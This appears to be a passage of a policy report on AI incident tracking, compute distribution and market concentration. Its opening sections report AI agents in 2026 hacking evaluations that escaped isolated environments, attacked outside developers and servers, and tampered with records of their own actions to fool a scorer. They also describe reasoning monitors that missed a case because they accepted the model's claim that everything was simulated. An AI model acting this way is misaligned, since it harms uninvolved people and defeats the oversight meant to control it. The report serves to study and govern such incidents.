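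AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so no agent escaped. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped every run within an hour. AISI blamed the agent's persistence, a hard task that was sometimes misconfigured, and its own failure to monitor the evaluation as it ran. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with alignment training did not need the instruction.

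### Sorting incidents by what failed

| What failed | Evidence from 2026 | Candidate constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment, and a misconfiguration connected Claude to the internet | Developer security |
| Monitoring | OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover the evaluations, and staff did not pass on what they saw in May | Developer security if nobody was watching, risk evaluation if people misjudged what they saw |
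| The model's own conduct | Models from both companies attacked outsiders to complete a test | Safety progress |
| Weight protection | None of these cases involved stolen weights | Developer security |
| Outside defenses | Hugging Face's servers were vulnerable, but the open-source maintainer rejected the malicious code | Societal resilience |

The table omits capability restraint because the evidence for it comes from what people do after a warning. OpenAI resumed testing after the July 5 outage, but poor communication explains this better than poor restraint does, because the people in charge lacked facts that colleagues had known since May.

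Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's and Meta's models got internet access by accident, and AISI gave its agents access on purpose. Martin thought the common factor was a lack of monitoring.

The developers' reconstructions support Martin. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already ran such monitors on many of its training runs, so extending them to evaluations would have been a small step and would probably have stopped the attack. On that evidence, developer security was the binding constraint in July.

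But the models' conduct failed in every case, while the containment arrangements varied, so better conduct would protect against a wider range of accidents. Some monitoring also depends on good conduct. When Anthropic tried its new reasoning monitors on the old incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Monitors that watch live and can block actions did catch it. Improving developer security was the quicker fix in July, but safety progress becomes more important as models get better at finding gaps in their surroundings and justifying what they do.

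### What the companies paused

OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called this the company's first pause of this kind for safety reasons. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company also began to require monitoring of the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

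OpenAI also took these measures because it had judged that Astra, an unreleased model with no part in the attack, presented a Critical hacking risk under its Preparedness Framework, which committed the company to pausing development at that level. OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders can't tell how long it would have paused for either reason alone, so the pause is poor evidence of how companies generally respond to incidents.

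Anthropic had already frozen its training environments for a month in the spring. It then stopped outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a system to detect and block attempts to leave a test. Anthropic reported that most of this work had resumed by August 31, although some environments were still waiting for manual review. Outside testers must now keep models off the internet by default, confirm that each task has a solution, state what is off limits, and monitor every run. Axios noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that neither company was stopping development altogether. Anthropic went further in November and delayed pretraining its next model.

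By the price test, these pauses are good evidence that containment and monitoring were scarce, because both companies gave up training time they valued highly. OpenAI also published a rough measure of how much it would give up for the new controls, which it expected to increase the computing needed for the affected parts of training by an average of 20%.

A near miss can also lead to a pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. OpenAI made this disclosure the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack.

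### Tests with the safeguards off

All these models were running without some of their usual protections, which developers and AISI remove to measure what a model can do at its most dangerous. In some exercises, the testers also misled the models or gave them impossible tasks. Many people therefore doubt that the incidents reveal much about the AI products that the public uses. In their view, the testers asked for hacking and switched off the protections that would have stopped it.

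The developers' experiments partly support this view. OpenAI found that the setup it uses for ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, its public model, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. It also thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

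AISI's follow-up research is the best reply. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a stated target. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone other than the target, and what reasons it gave when it held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
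|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

So the July incident was not a fluke, although Mythos 5 behaved unusually badly. A model's reasons for not attacking matter as much as how often it attacks. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but mostly because attacking looked difficult, and a more capable model with the same disposition might have gone ahead.

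The researchers also tested whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its victim was fictional. They resumed a simulated copy of the original attack after adding up to 16 statements to the model's notes, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run, even though it usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. When the notes also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Some confusion about what was real may have contributed to the original incident, but it does not explain these results.

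The rates are less reliable. In Anthropic's replication of a faulty hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. AISI's figures for the two newer models were 1% and 0.3%. Mythos 5 did much worse than the newer models in both tests, but the newer models' rates differed widely between the tests.

The successors may also have recognized the test. In AISI's runs, Mythos 5 reasoned that it might be in an alignment test only 2% of the time, while the newer Claude models considered this much more often. Astra presents a different difficulty. In 89% of its runs, it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it may have attacked more freely because it thought nothing was real.

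Some users get models without these safeguards. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defenders, receive Mythos 5 without the filters built into Fable 5. AI companies also run models that the public never sees. The July incidents are therefore weak evidence about public chatbots but strong evidence about AI companies, their testers and their trusted partners, who use the most capable models with the fewest restrictions.

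Incidents can also lead to better tests. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the institute tested Astra for this behavior before the model's public release, only two months after AISI's own incident. The result is hard to interpret, but AISI had used an incident, which is a lagging indicator, to develop a test that can serve as a leading indicator.

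### Correcting a count for disclosure

Four organizations disclosed intrusions of this kind within a few weeks of each other, partly because OpenAI's announcement prompted others to look. The cluster may therefore not reflect a sudden rise in dangerous behavior. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January but went unnoticed until August. Analysts should plot incidents by the date they happened and record the disclosure date separately.

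If people disclose a known share of incidents, then

estimated incidents = reports ÷ share disclosed.

Suppose reports rise from 4 to 12 a quarter while the share disclosed rises from 20% to 60%. The underlying number is 20 in both quarters. The answer depends heavily on the share:

| Quarter | Reports | Share disclosed | Estimated incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 4 | 20% | 20 |
| Later | 12 | 60% | 20 |
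| Later, if disclosure rose less | 12 | 40% | 30 |
| Later, if disclosure did not change | 12 | 20% | 60 |

Nobody knows the true share for AI incidents. When two searches cover the same records, their overlap gives some idea of how many incidents both missed. If one search finds *n*<sub>1</sub> incidents, the other finds *n*<sub>2</sub>, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub>/*m*. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching animals, marking and releasing them, and then catching a second sample.

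Anthropic's searches allow a rough version of this calculation. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. A later search of 481 million transcripts found four, including those three. The estimated total is 3 × 4/3 = 4, so the company had apparently found them all. But the formula assumes that the searches were independent, and both relied on AI to look for signs of internet access, so neither would have found incidents that left no such signs. Four is therefore a reasonable estimate for this kind of intrusion and a minimum for misbehavior in general.

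The count also depends on what counts as one incident. AISI's case could be counted as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions. The attack on Hugging Face was one incident involving 700 agents. Analysts should choose one unit, use it consistently and record severity separately.

Exposure also matters, since a company that runs twice as many tests will have about twice as many incidents even if its models behave no worse. Dividing incidents by the number of runs corrects for this, but only if the runs are comparable. Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of roughly 141,000. The rates are about 1 in 5 and 1 in 23,500, but little can be inferred about the models from the gap, because AISI gave every agent internet access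 and a hard task, while the 141,000 runs covered a wide mixture of exercises.

A count of zero incidents is informative only if someone has searched for them. METR announced in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no agents hacking outsiders. By early August, AISI had searched around 40,000 of its old transcripts for undetected cases. A tester that has never searched may also report zero, which an analyst should record as missing data.

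### Databases and legal duties

Public databases record incidents that reach the press. The nonprofit AI Incident Database collects and edits reports of harm, while the OECD uses software to find incidents in the news. The OECD also records hazards, events that could plausibly have led to harm. Both collections are useful for finding cases and comparing their causes, but their totals partly reflect what journalists choose to cover. Neither would have included the January intrusion before Anthropic disclosed it.

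Legal duties could produce more complete records, because they do not depend on publicity or goodwill. Three sets of rules apply to developers of the most capable models:

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents: stolen or altered weights, or loss of control, causing death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
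| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, with a definition close to California's | 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay. A voluntary code sets 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights, 10 for deaths and 15 for most other harm |

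These definitions leave out most near misses. The Claude intrusions injured nobody, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so California's law probably did not require a report. OpenAI's agents come closer to meeting the definition, because they tampered with records of their own actions to fool a scorer. But California's deception clause excludes evaluations designed to provoke such behavior and requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could argue about whether either condition rules this case out. AISI is a government tester, so developers' duty to report does not apply to it.

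The EU's rules have a different gap, because their duties for general-purpose models apply mainly to models companies put on the market. The Next Web reported that these duties may not cover the internal research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. An internal model can do as much damage as a public one, so this gap seriously weakens any record that relies on the law.

Political pressure led to some further disclosure. CyberScoop reported that before OpenAI's technical report came out, 15 state attorneys general asked the company for more details and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. Disclosures that follow a public scandal tend to cover events people already know about.

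New reporting duties will also make the trend harder to interpret. If reports rise in early 2027, part of the rise will come from better disclosure, because New York's law will have just taken effect. Analysts could limit this problem by also keeping a separate count of the incidents that California's older definition covers.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

Decades of software flaw counts show how a bottleneck can move. For most of that time, finding a serious flaw took scarce expertise, but AI has made it much easier. By mid-November 2026, the year's total of recorded vulnerabilities had passed 100,000, more than twice the figure for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI.

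The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, but if the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, to about 1,400. The share for 2026 may still rise, because flaws recorded in the autumn have had little time to attract attackers. However, attackers may have been using some of these flaws before anyone recorded them, in which case better detection explains part of the increase.

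Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its AI has found in other people's software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Maintainers have to confirm each report, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else, and many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

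As with Anthropic's vetting backlog, finding more flaws now mostly lengthens the queue, so extra capacity is worth more in fixing flaws than in finding them. Both belong to societal resilience, so this changes the remedy but not the top-level diagnosis. Money for maintainers, or AI that writes and tests repairs, would now do more good than another search.

The 4% figure probably exaggerates the delay, because many reports may be recent and the ledger may omit some completed fixes. A fairer measure would be the share of flaws reported in a given month that had fixes after 30, 90 and 180 days. If those shares rose for later months while new reports kept arriving at the same pace, the repair bottleneck would be easing. The next delay to watch would then be the one Epoch AI found in Firefox, between publishing a fix and getting it to users.

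## Tracking who holds compute and how it is used

After the break-ins of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training. Such a pause protects the public only while nobody else can build an equally dangerous system, so capability restraint depends on how many developers could build one. For the most capable models, the best guide to that number is compute, the processing power of the chips in data centers. A single refusal can defeat the effort, so restraint is harder to achieve when thirty companies have enough compute to train a certain model than when three do.

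Compute is easier to count than talent or ideas. The United Nations (2025) notes that inspectors could measure it, for example in operations per second, and that only a few companies have enough for frontier work.

### Where the chips are

Almost all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, so customs records show where most of them go next. Epoch AI used these records to estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips, nearly double its share of compute, because it depends more on weaker chips.

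Estimates of American compute range from about six to nine times China's. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* put the American share at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of 6.4. Epoch's figures and *America and China*, an essay by the analyst Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency, both imply a ratio of about seven. The research organization Forethought gives the highest figure, nine to one. These sources measure different things over different periods, so they don't show whether the gap is widening.

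A ratio also doesn't show how much compute the smaller party has. In July 2026, Epoch counted more than 60 very large AI data centers in operation or under construction, only three of them in China (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Together, the 60-plus centers had the capacity of about 12 million H100s, the Nvidia chip analysts use as a standard unit. That was roughly 27% of the compute deployed worldwide, which implies a world total of about 44 million H100 equivalents. China's tenth of that total would be more than four million H100 equivalents.

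These totals go out of date quickly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, reports that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Raw compute can also understate what the chips can do. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Analysts who want to know how many AI workers a country could deploy should therefore track both.

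Customs records show where chips arrive, but not who uses them. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. Chinese developers have also rented American chips in overseas data centers, and smugglers have moved chips past the export controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. In November, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its trade restriction list. A new US rule that month closed the loophole that had allowed overseas rentals.

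Rhodium Group compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. It projected the gap under two American policies:

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent compute through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
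| Enforce strict controls on rentals, smuggling and exports | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

By 2030, China's own chip production will matter about as much as American policy. An analyst should therefore track Chinese production as well as exports. They should also record separately where compute is, who owns it and who uses it.

### What a training run costs, and why a fixed threshold erodes

To count the actors who could train a given model, start with the number of operations it takes:

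chips needed = operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds available).

An H100 achieves roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in training. At that speed, and at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days and costs about $140 million. The average site in Epoch's count, with some 200,000 H100 equivalents, could finish it in about two weeks. China's four million H100 equivalents could in principle support more than a hundred such runs at once. Many actors could therefore be able to train a model of this size despite a wide American lead, and an agreement to restrain training at that level would need far more signatories than one covering only the frontier.

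Better algorithms add to the number of actors every year. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, as in the example Anthropic uses for its AI research threshold, then after *t* years

compute needed = 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 3<sup>*t*</sup>.

| Years after the first run | Operations for the same result | Chips for 90 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 32,000 | $140 million |
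| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 11,000 | $46 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,600 | $15 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,200 | $5 million |

These costs cover only the final run, not salaries, experiments or failed attempts. Newcomers also need the better algorithms, which leading companies try to keep secret. The table therefore gives an upper limit on how fast the number of capable actors grows, unless AI speeds up research itself. If algorithms improved twice as fast, the compute needed would fall ninefold a year, and the changes shown over the table's first two years would take only one.

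This is a problem for laws that use training compute to decide which models to cover. California's frontier AI law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> pose systemic risk. Two years after the first model crosses California's threshold, another developer could match it with a ninth of the compute and fall outside the law. That second model would still be just above the EU's threshold, but an equally capable model trained a year later would fall below it.

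Fixed thresholds also fail in the opposite direction. A developer whose share of world compute stays the same can do a training run about eleven times larger after two years, so a rule written for a few leading companies gradually covers many ordinary models. Legislators would have to lower the threshold about threefold a year to keep covering the same capability, but raise it to keep covering only the leading developers. Because one threshold can't do both, compute works better as a simple first filter for determining who must run capability tests, with the safeguards then based on the test results.

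Legislators also have to define which compute counts toward a threshold, because a distilled model may need little training compute of its own but depend on a teacher model that needed a great deal. Outsiders often don't know how much compute the largest models were trained with. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that companies could publish the training compute of every model right away, since they already know it. That would let outsiders check who is over a legal threshold and measure how fast the threshold is eroding.

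### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

The strongest practical objection to American restraint is that China would overtake the United States. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, for Forethought, Parrack (2026) replies that the United States leads by only a few months in research but by several years in compute, and that pacing uses up some of the research lead but not the compute lead.

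Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. More compute allows more experiments and more AI researchers, but research speed rises less than proportionally. He estimates that when the two labs' models are equally capable, the American lab does research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. The American lab could match its rival's pace with about 29% of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

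He makes a similar argument about deployment. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China spends half a unit on research and one American lab spends the same, the United States has 8.5 units left to run AI workers and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. The ratio falls to 14 to 1 if four American labs each spend half a unit, which is more realistic while they compete.

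Parrack considers three objections. The first is that China might pool its compute when American companies can't. Suppose four American labs have 2 units each and China combines its 1 unit into one project. Each American lab then has twice the project's compute and, by the square-root rule, does research about 1.4 times as fast. The American advantage is smaller but remains, and a lab could use a quarter of its own compute to match a Chinese research effort of half a unit.

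Export controls might also fail, which is the most serious of the three possibilities. Anthropic has described a scenario for 2028 in which Chinese firms exploit loopholes in the controls and catch up. In Rhodium Group's least favorable projection, the national gap falls from seven to three by 2030. If each lab's edge shrank in proportion, from 3.5 to 1.5, American labs would research only about 1.2 times as fast. An American slowdown therefore sacrifices little only while the controls hold, so chip smuggling and overseas rentals are useful leading indicators of how long that will remain true.

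The remaining objection is that the United States could lose its lead by accident. On Parrack's figures, the country could set its research spending at twice China's and still pull further ahead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues add in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slower American progress would also slow China, by leaving Chinese companies with weaker models to distill and less valuable secrets to steal. Both replies are reasonable, but they assume that American officials can see how fast Chinese research is moving. If a Chinese lab did get ahead, its better models would do more research per chip, so extra American compute would recover less of the lead than the 1.9 figure implies.

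A large lead makes it easier for the United States to slow down alone but may make a joint agreement harder to reach. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. The two countries together hold about 82% of the compute in Epoch's records. The other 18%, which is more than China's share, is in third countries, so an agreement would also have to cover data centers there.

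### Disclosing what the chips do

Compute ownership shows what a company could do, but the company can use the same chips to train a stronger model, study how to control one or answer customers' questions. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed that companies regularly publish the shares of their compute going to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify those shares (Lifland 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*).

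Lifland argues that almost any plan for pacing needs such disclosures, even one that never mentions compute. A company might promise not to use a new model internally for a month, or to monitor every training run, but it could break either promise on unmonitored chips. Auditors would therefore have to check that the compute they can see is split as the company claims, and that the company has no other compute.

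Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how this could work. A company logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used and the person or program responsible. It converts the hours into H100 equivalents. AI and human reviewers then sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities, and the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In an invented example, the disclosure reads:

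| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer traffic that the company also trains on | 2% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% |
| Research that does not advance capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Each report would also include an estimate of its error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from the non-capability category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If 10% of the compute in that category went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabeled project 96% of the time, compared with 45% of the time if only 2% did. The auditor would still have to recognize that the project was mislabeled, and sampling can't catch work that a company never logged or that it ran on rented chips.

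Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even against a company trying to cheat. If they mean six percentage points of all compute, auditors could easily confirm that capability research had fallen from 66% to 20%, the cut in the proposal's example of pacing. But they couldn't tell a 4% safety share from 1% or 8%. The disclosures are therefore better suited to verifying restraint than to ranking companies by their investment in safety. They would also undercount safety work, because any project that advances both safety and capabilities goes into the capability category. (A cap on research compute could later build on the same reports, as an alternative to safety-based triggers.)

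The little evidence available suggests that safety's share of compute is small. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. At least 73% of compute spending did not serve paying customers, and research was at most part of that, so safety's share of the total may have been around 4%. Anthropic based its estimate on best-effort labels, and it plans its compute as a single pool instead of by workload, so an auditor would need records that the company does not yet keep. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence over four years.

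Safety research's small share of compute is only weak evidence that compute limits its progress. In Anthropic's vetting backlog, human judgment was scarce, and more chips would not have cleared the queue. Applying the dependence test both to safety work that needs many chips and to safety work that needs few would give better evidence.

### Who should give up compute for safety

To give safety research more compute, a lab has to take it from either customers or capability research. Gan's model compares these two sources over an 18-month "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. At first, the modeled lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers.

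Let *F* be capability, *K* the lab's growing stock of compute, *S* its safety knowledge, and *x* and *s* the shares going to capability and safety research. The baseline has three main equations:

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) √(*xK*)

d*S*/d*t* = σ [½ + ½ √(*s*/0.05)]

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) d*F*/d*t*] e<sup>−*S*</sup>

Capability research speeds up as the models doing it improve, and φ(*F*) represents this effect. Half of safety learning needs no compute, and the other half has diminishing returns to compute, so tripling the safety share makes learning only about 37% faster. The hazard is the monthly risk of permanently losing control of AI. One part, *h*(*F*), accumulates while a lab has a dangerous model, and the other, *k*(*F*), comes from each step to a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both. According to Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a year of safety research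 at the starting share multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. If *H* is the total hazard over the period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>.

A regulator chooses the shares to make *H* as small as possible, within two limits. In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no level of capability can be reached more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit represents the risk that a rival might otherwise overtake.

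Taking compute from customers costs them services now but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous level, so it removes 25% more hazard per unit of compute. But it also postpones better models, and postpones the day when the lab finishes its capability research and can turn that compute over to customers. Whether this second delay costs much depends on how much of the freed compute customers could use:

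| After the takeoff period | Hazard removed per unit of lost service, taking from customers | Taking from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the freed compute | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Customers can use none of it | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Taking compute from customers is a smaller sacrifice than taking it from capability research if customers would receive more than 63.5% of compute once the period ends. Below that share, taking it from capability research is the smaller sacrifice. If the regulator is willing to accept a loss of services above about 30%, customers have so little compute left that taking it from capability research is the smaller sacrifice in both rows.

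In the main case, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. Moving compute from customers to safety research, so that safety's share stays at 14.8%, lowers the chance to 58%. Concentrating the same total loss to customers early lowers it to 51%. Under that plan, safety research starts with more than a third of compute and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Early research protects against nearly all the later hazard, and customers lose less by giving up compute early, when the models serving them are weaker.

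Gan took the 75% as an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also judged that a safety-focused regime would cut the risk to 40%. He interpreted that regime as a 12-month pause and set the productivity of safety research so that the pause would produce that reduction. If full speed carries a 25% risk instead, the same plan lowers it to 14%. In both cases the plan removes slightly less than half of the total hazard, and that proportion is the more informative result. The proportion depends heavily on safety research being as productive as the judgment about the pause implies, and nobody has measured that productivity.

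Whether to take compute from capability research or from customers also depends on the assumptions. If capability research uses more than 64% of compute, slowing it sacrifices less than cutting service to customers, however much compute customers could use. Anthropic may be past that point, because according to its accounts, paying customers made up at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. But the rest also includes free users and internal use. Taking compute from capability research also looks better if customers gain little from each extra unit of service, while taking it from customers looks better if safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes.

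Gan also assumes that safety research does not speed up capabilities and that the regulator can see how the lab uses its compute, which the proposed disclosures would allow. The most optimistic assumption is that the danger ends with the takeoff period, because an AI that is still under control at that point can help align its successors. Without that assumption, a constant customer-funded plan with the same 11.5% sacrifice leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe in Gan's model.

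## Measuring market concentration and developers' leads

Compute shows who could train a frontier model, but analysts need two more measures to tell who has trained one and who has the customers. Concentration is how unevenly developers share the business. A lead is how many months the front-runner is ahead in capability. Both matter for capability restraint. Concentration gives a rough idea of how many companies would have to agree to a slowdown, and a lead limits how long the front-runner can slow down alone before a rival overtakes it.

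Market concentration and a developer's lead can change independently. A developer extends its lead when it trains a much better model, even if it keeps the model internal and gains no customers. It may also gain many customers by halving its prices, without improving its model.

### The concentration index

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. If five developers have 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of a market, the index is

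40² + 30² + 15² + 10² + 5² = 2,850.

Five equal developers would give 5 × 20² = 2,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would have the same index, so the unequal market is about as concentrated as one with 3.5 equal companies. A merger between companies with shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab* to the index. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and a merger there is presumed to harm competition if it adds more than 100 points.

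An analyst can sometimes classify a market without knowing the exact shares. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counts four AI labs as the biggest. If those four together had 85% of a market, the index would be at least 1,806, because it is lowest when they split that share equally.

Revenue shares depend on how developers record their sales. A developer that sells through a cloud company that keeps part of the price may record the full price or only what it receives. Suppose the largest developer in the example makes half its sales through partners that keep a quarter of the price. If it records only what it receives instead of the full price, its revenue falls from 40 to 35 and the market's total from 100 to 95. The index then drops from 2,850 to 2,742, even though no customer has switched developers. This change is larger than the 100 points in the merger guidelines.

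Annualized revenue, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, can also mislead. If a company's monthly revenue rises steadily from $1 billion to $3 billion over a year, it takes in about $24 billion but can report annualized revenue of $36 billion. Comparing that figure with a rival's actual revenue for the year would exaggerate the growing company's share.

Usage shares also differ from revenue shares. A chatbot with many free users has a large share of users and a small share of revenue, while one engineer's agents may do more work than thousands of people chatting. Open-weight models that people run on their own machines may not appear in either measure. Revenue and usage are reasonable guides to how much customers depend on one company. Counting the developers near the frontier is better for assessing capability restraint, because a lab with no products has no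 market share but can still break a slowdown.

### How many months ahead

Analysts can measure a developer's lead, like the open-weight lag, as the time between the front-runner reaching a score on an independent capability index and a rival matching it.

An analyst can estimate a lead that no rival has closed yet by converting the gap in index points into months. On Epoch AI's index, 8 points corresponded to about four months in May 2026, or about 2 points a month. At that rate, a developer 3 points ahead has a lead of about six weeks, and an error of 2 points in the gap changes the estimate by a month. The estimate also depends on the pace of progress, so an 8-point lead would be only two months if the frontier moved at 4 points a month.

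A company considering a pause needs to know how fast its rivals are improving. If it stops while 8 points ahead, a rival gaining 1 point a month would catch up in eight months, and one gaining 4 points a month would catch up in two.

Leads also differ by skill. In spring 2026, Anthropic led OpenAI in hacking by only a few weeks on short tasks, but by longer on building exploits.

Release dates can give a false picture of which developer is ahead. Suppose one company releases a model in March, a month after finishing it, and a rival releases an equally capable one in July, five months after finishing it. The public lead is four months, but both companies finished in February. This concern is realistic, because Anthropic decided in August 2026 to keep a stronger model internal. An index of released models measures the lead in products, and the lead in development could be longer or shorter.

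### Why a close race can raise risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a close race leads developers to take risks. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward rivals. A team can win by skimping on safety when μ is small, but capability usually decides the race when μ is large.

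Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it also makes the victories it would have had anyway more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

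*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. More teams mean less safety, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to fear from making its own victory dangerous. Enmity and the number of teams enter as a product, so halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams.

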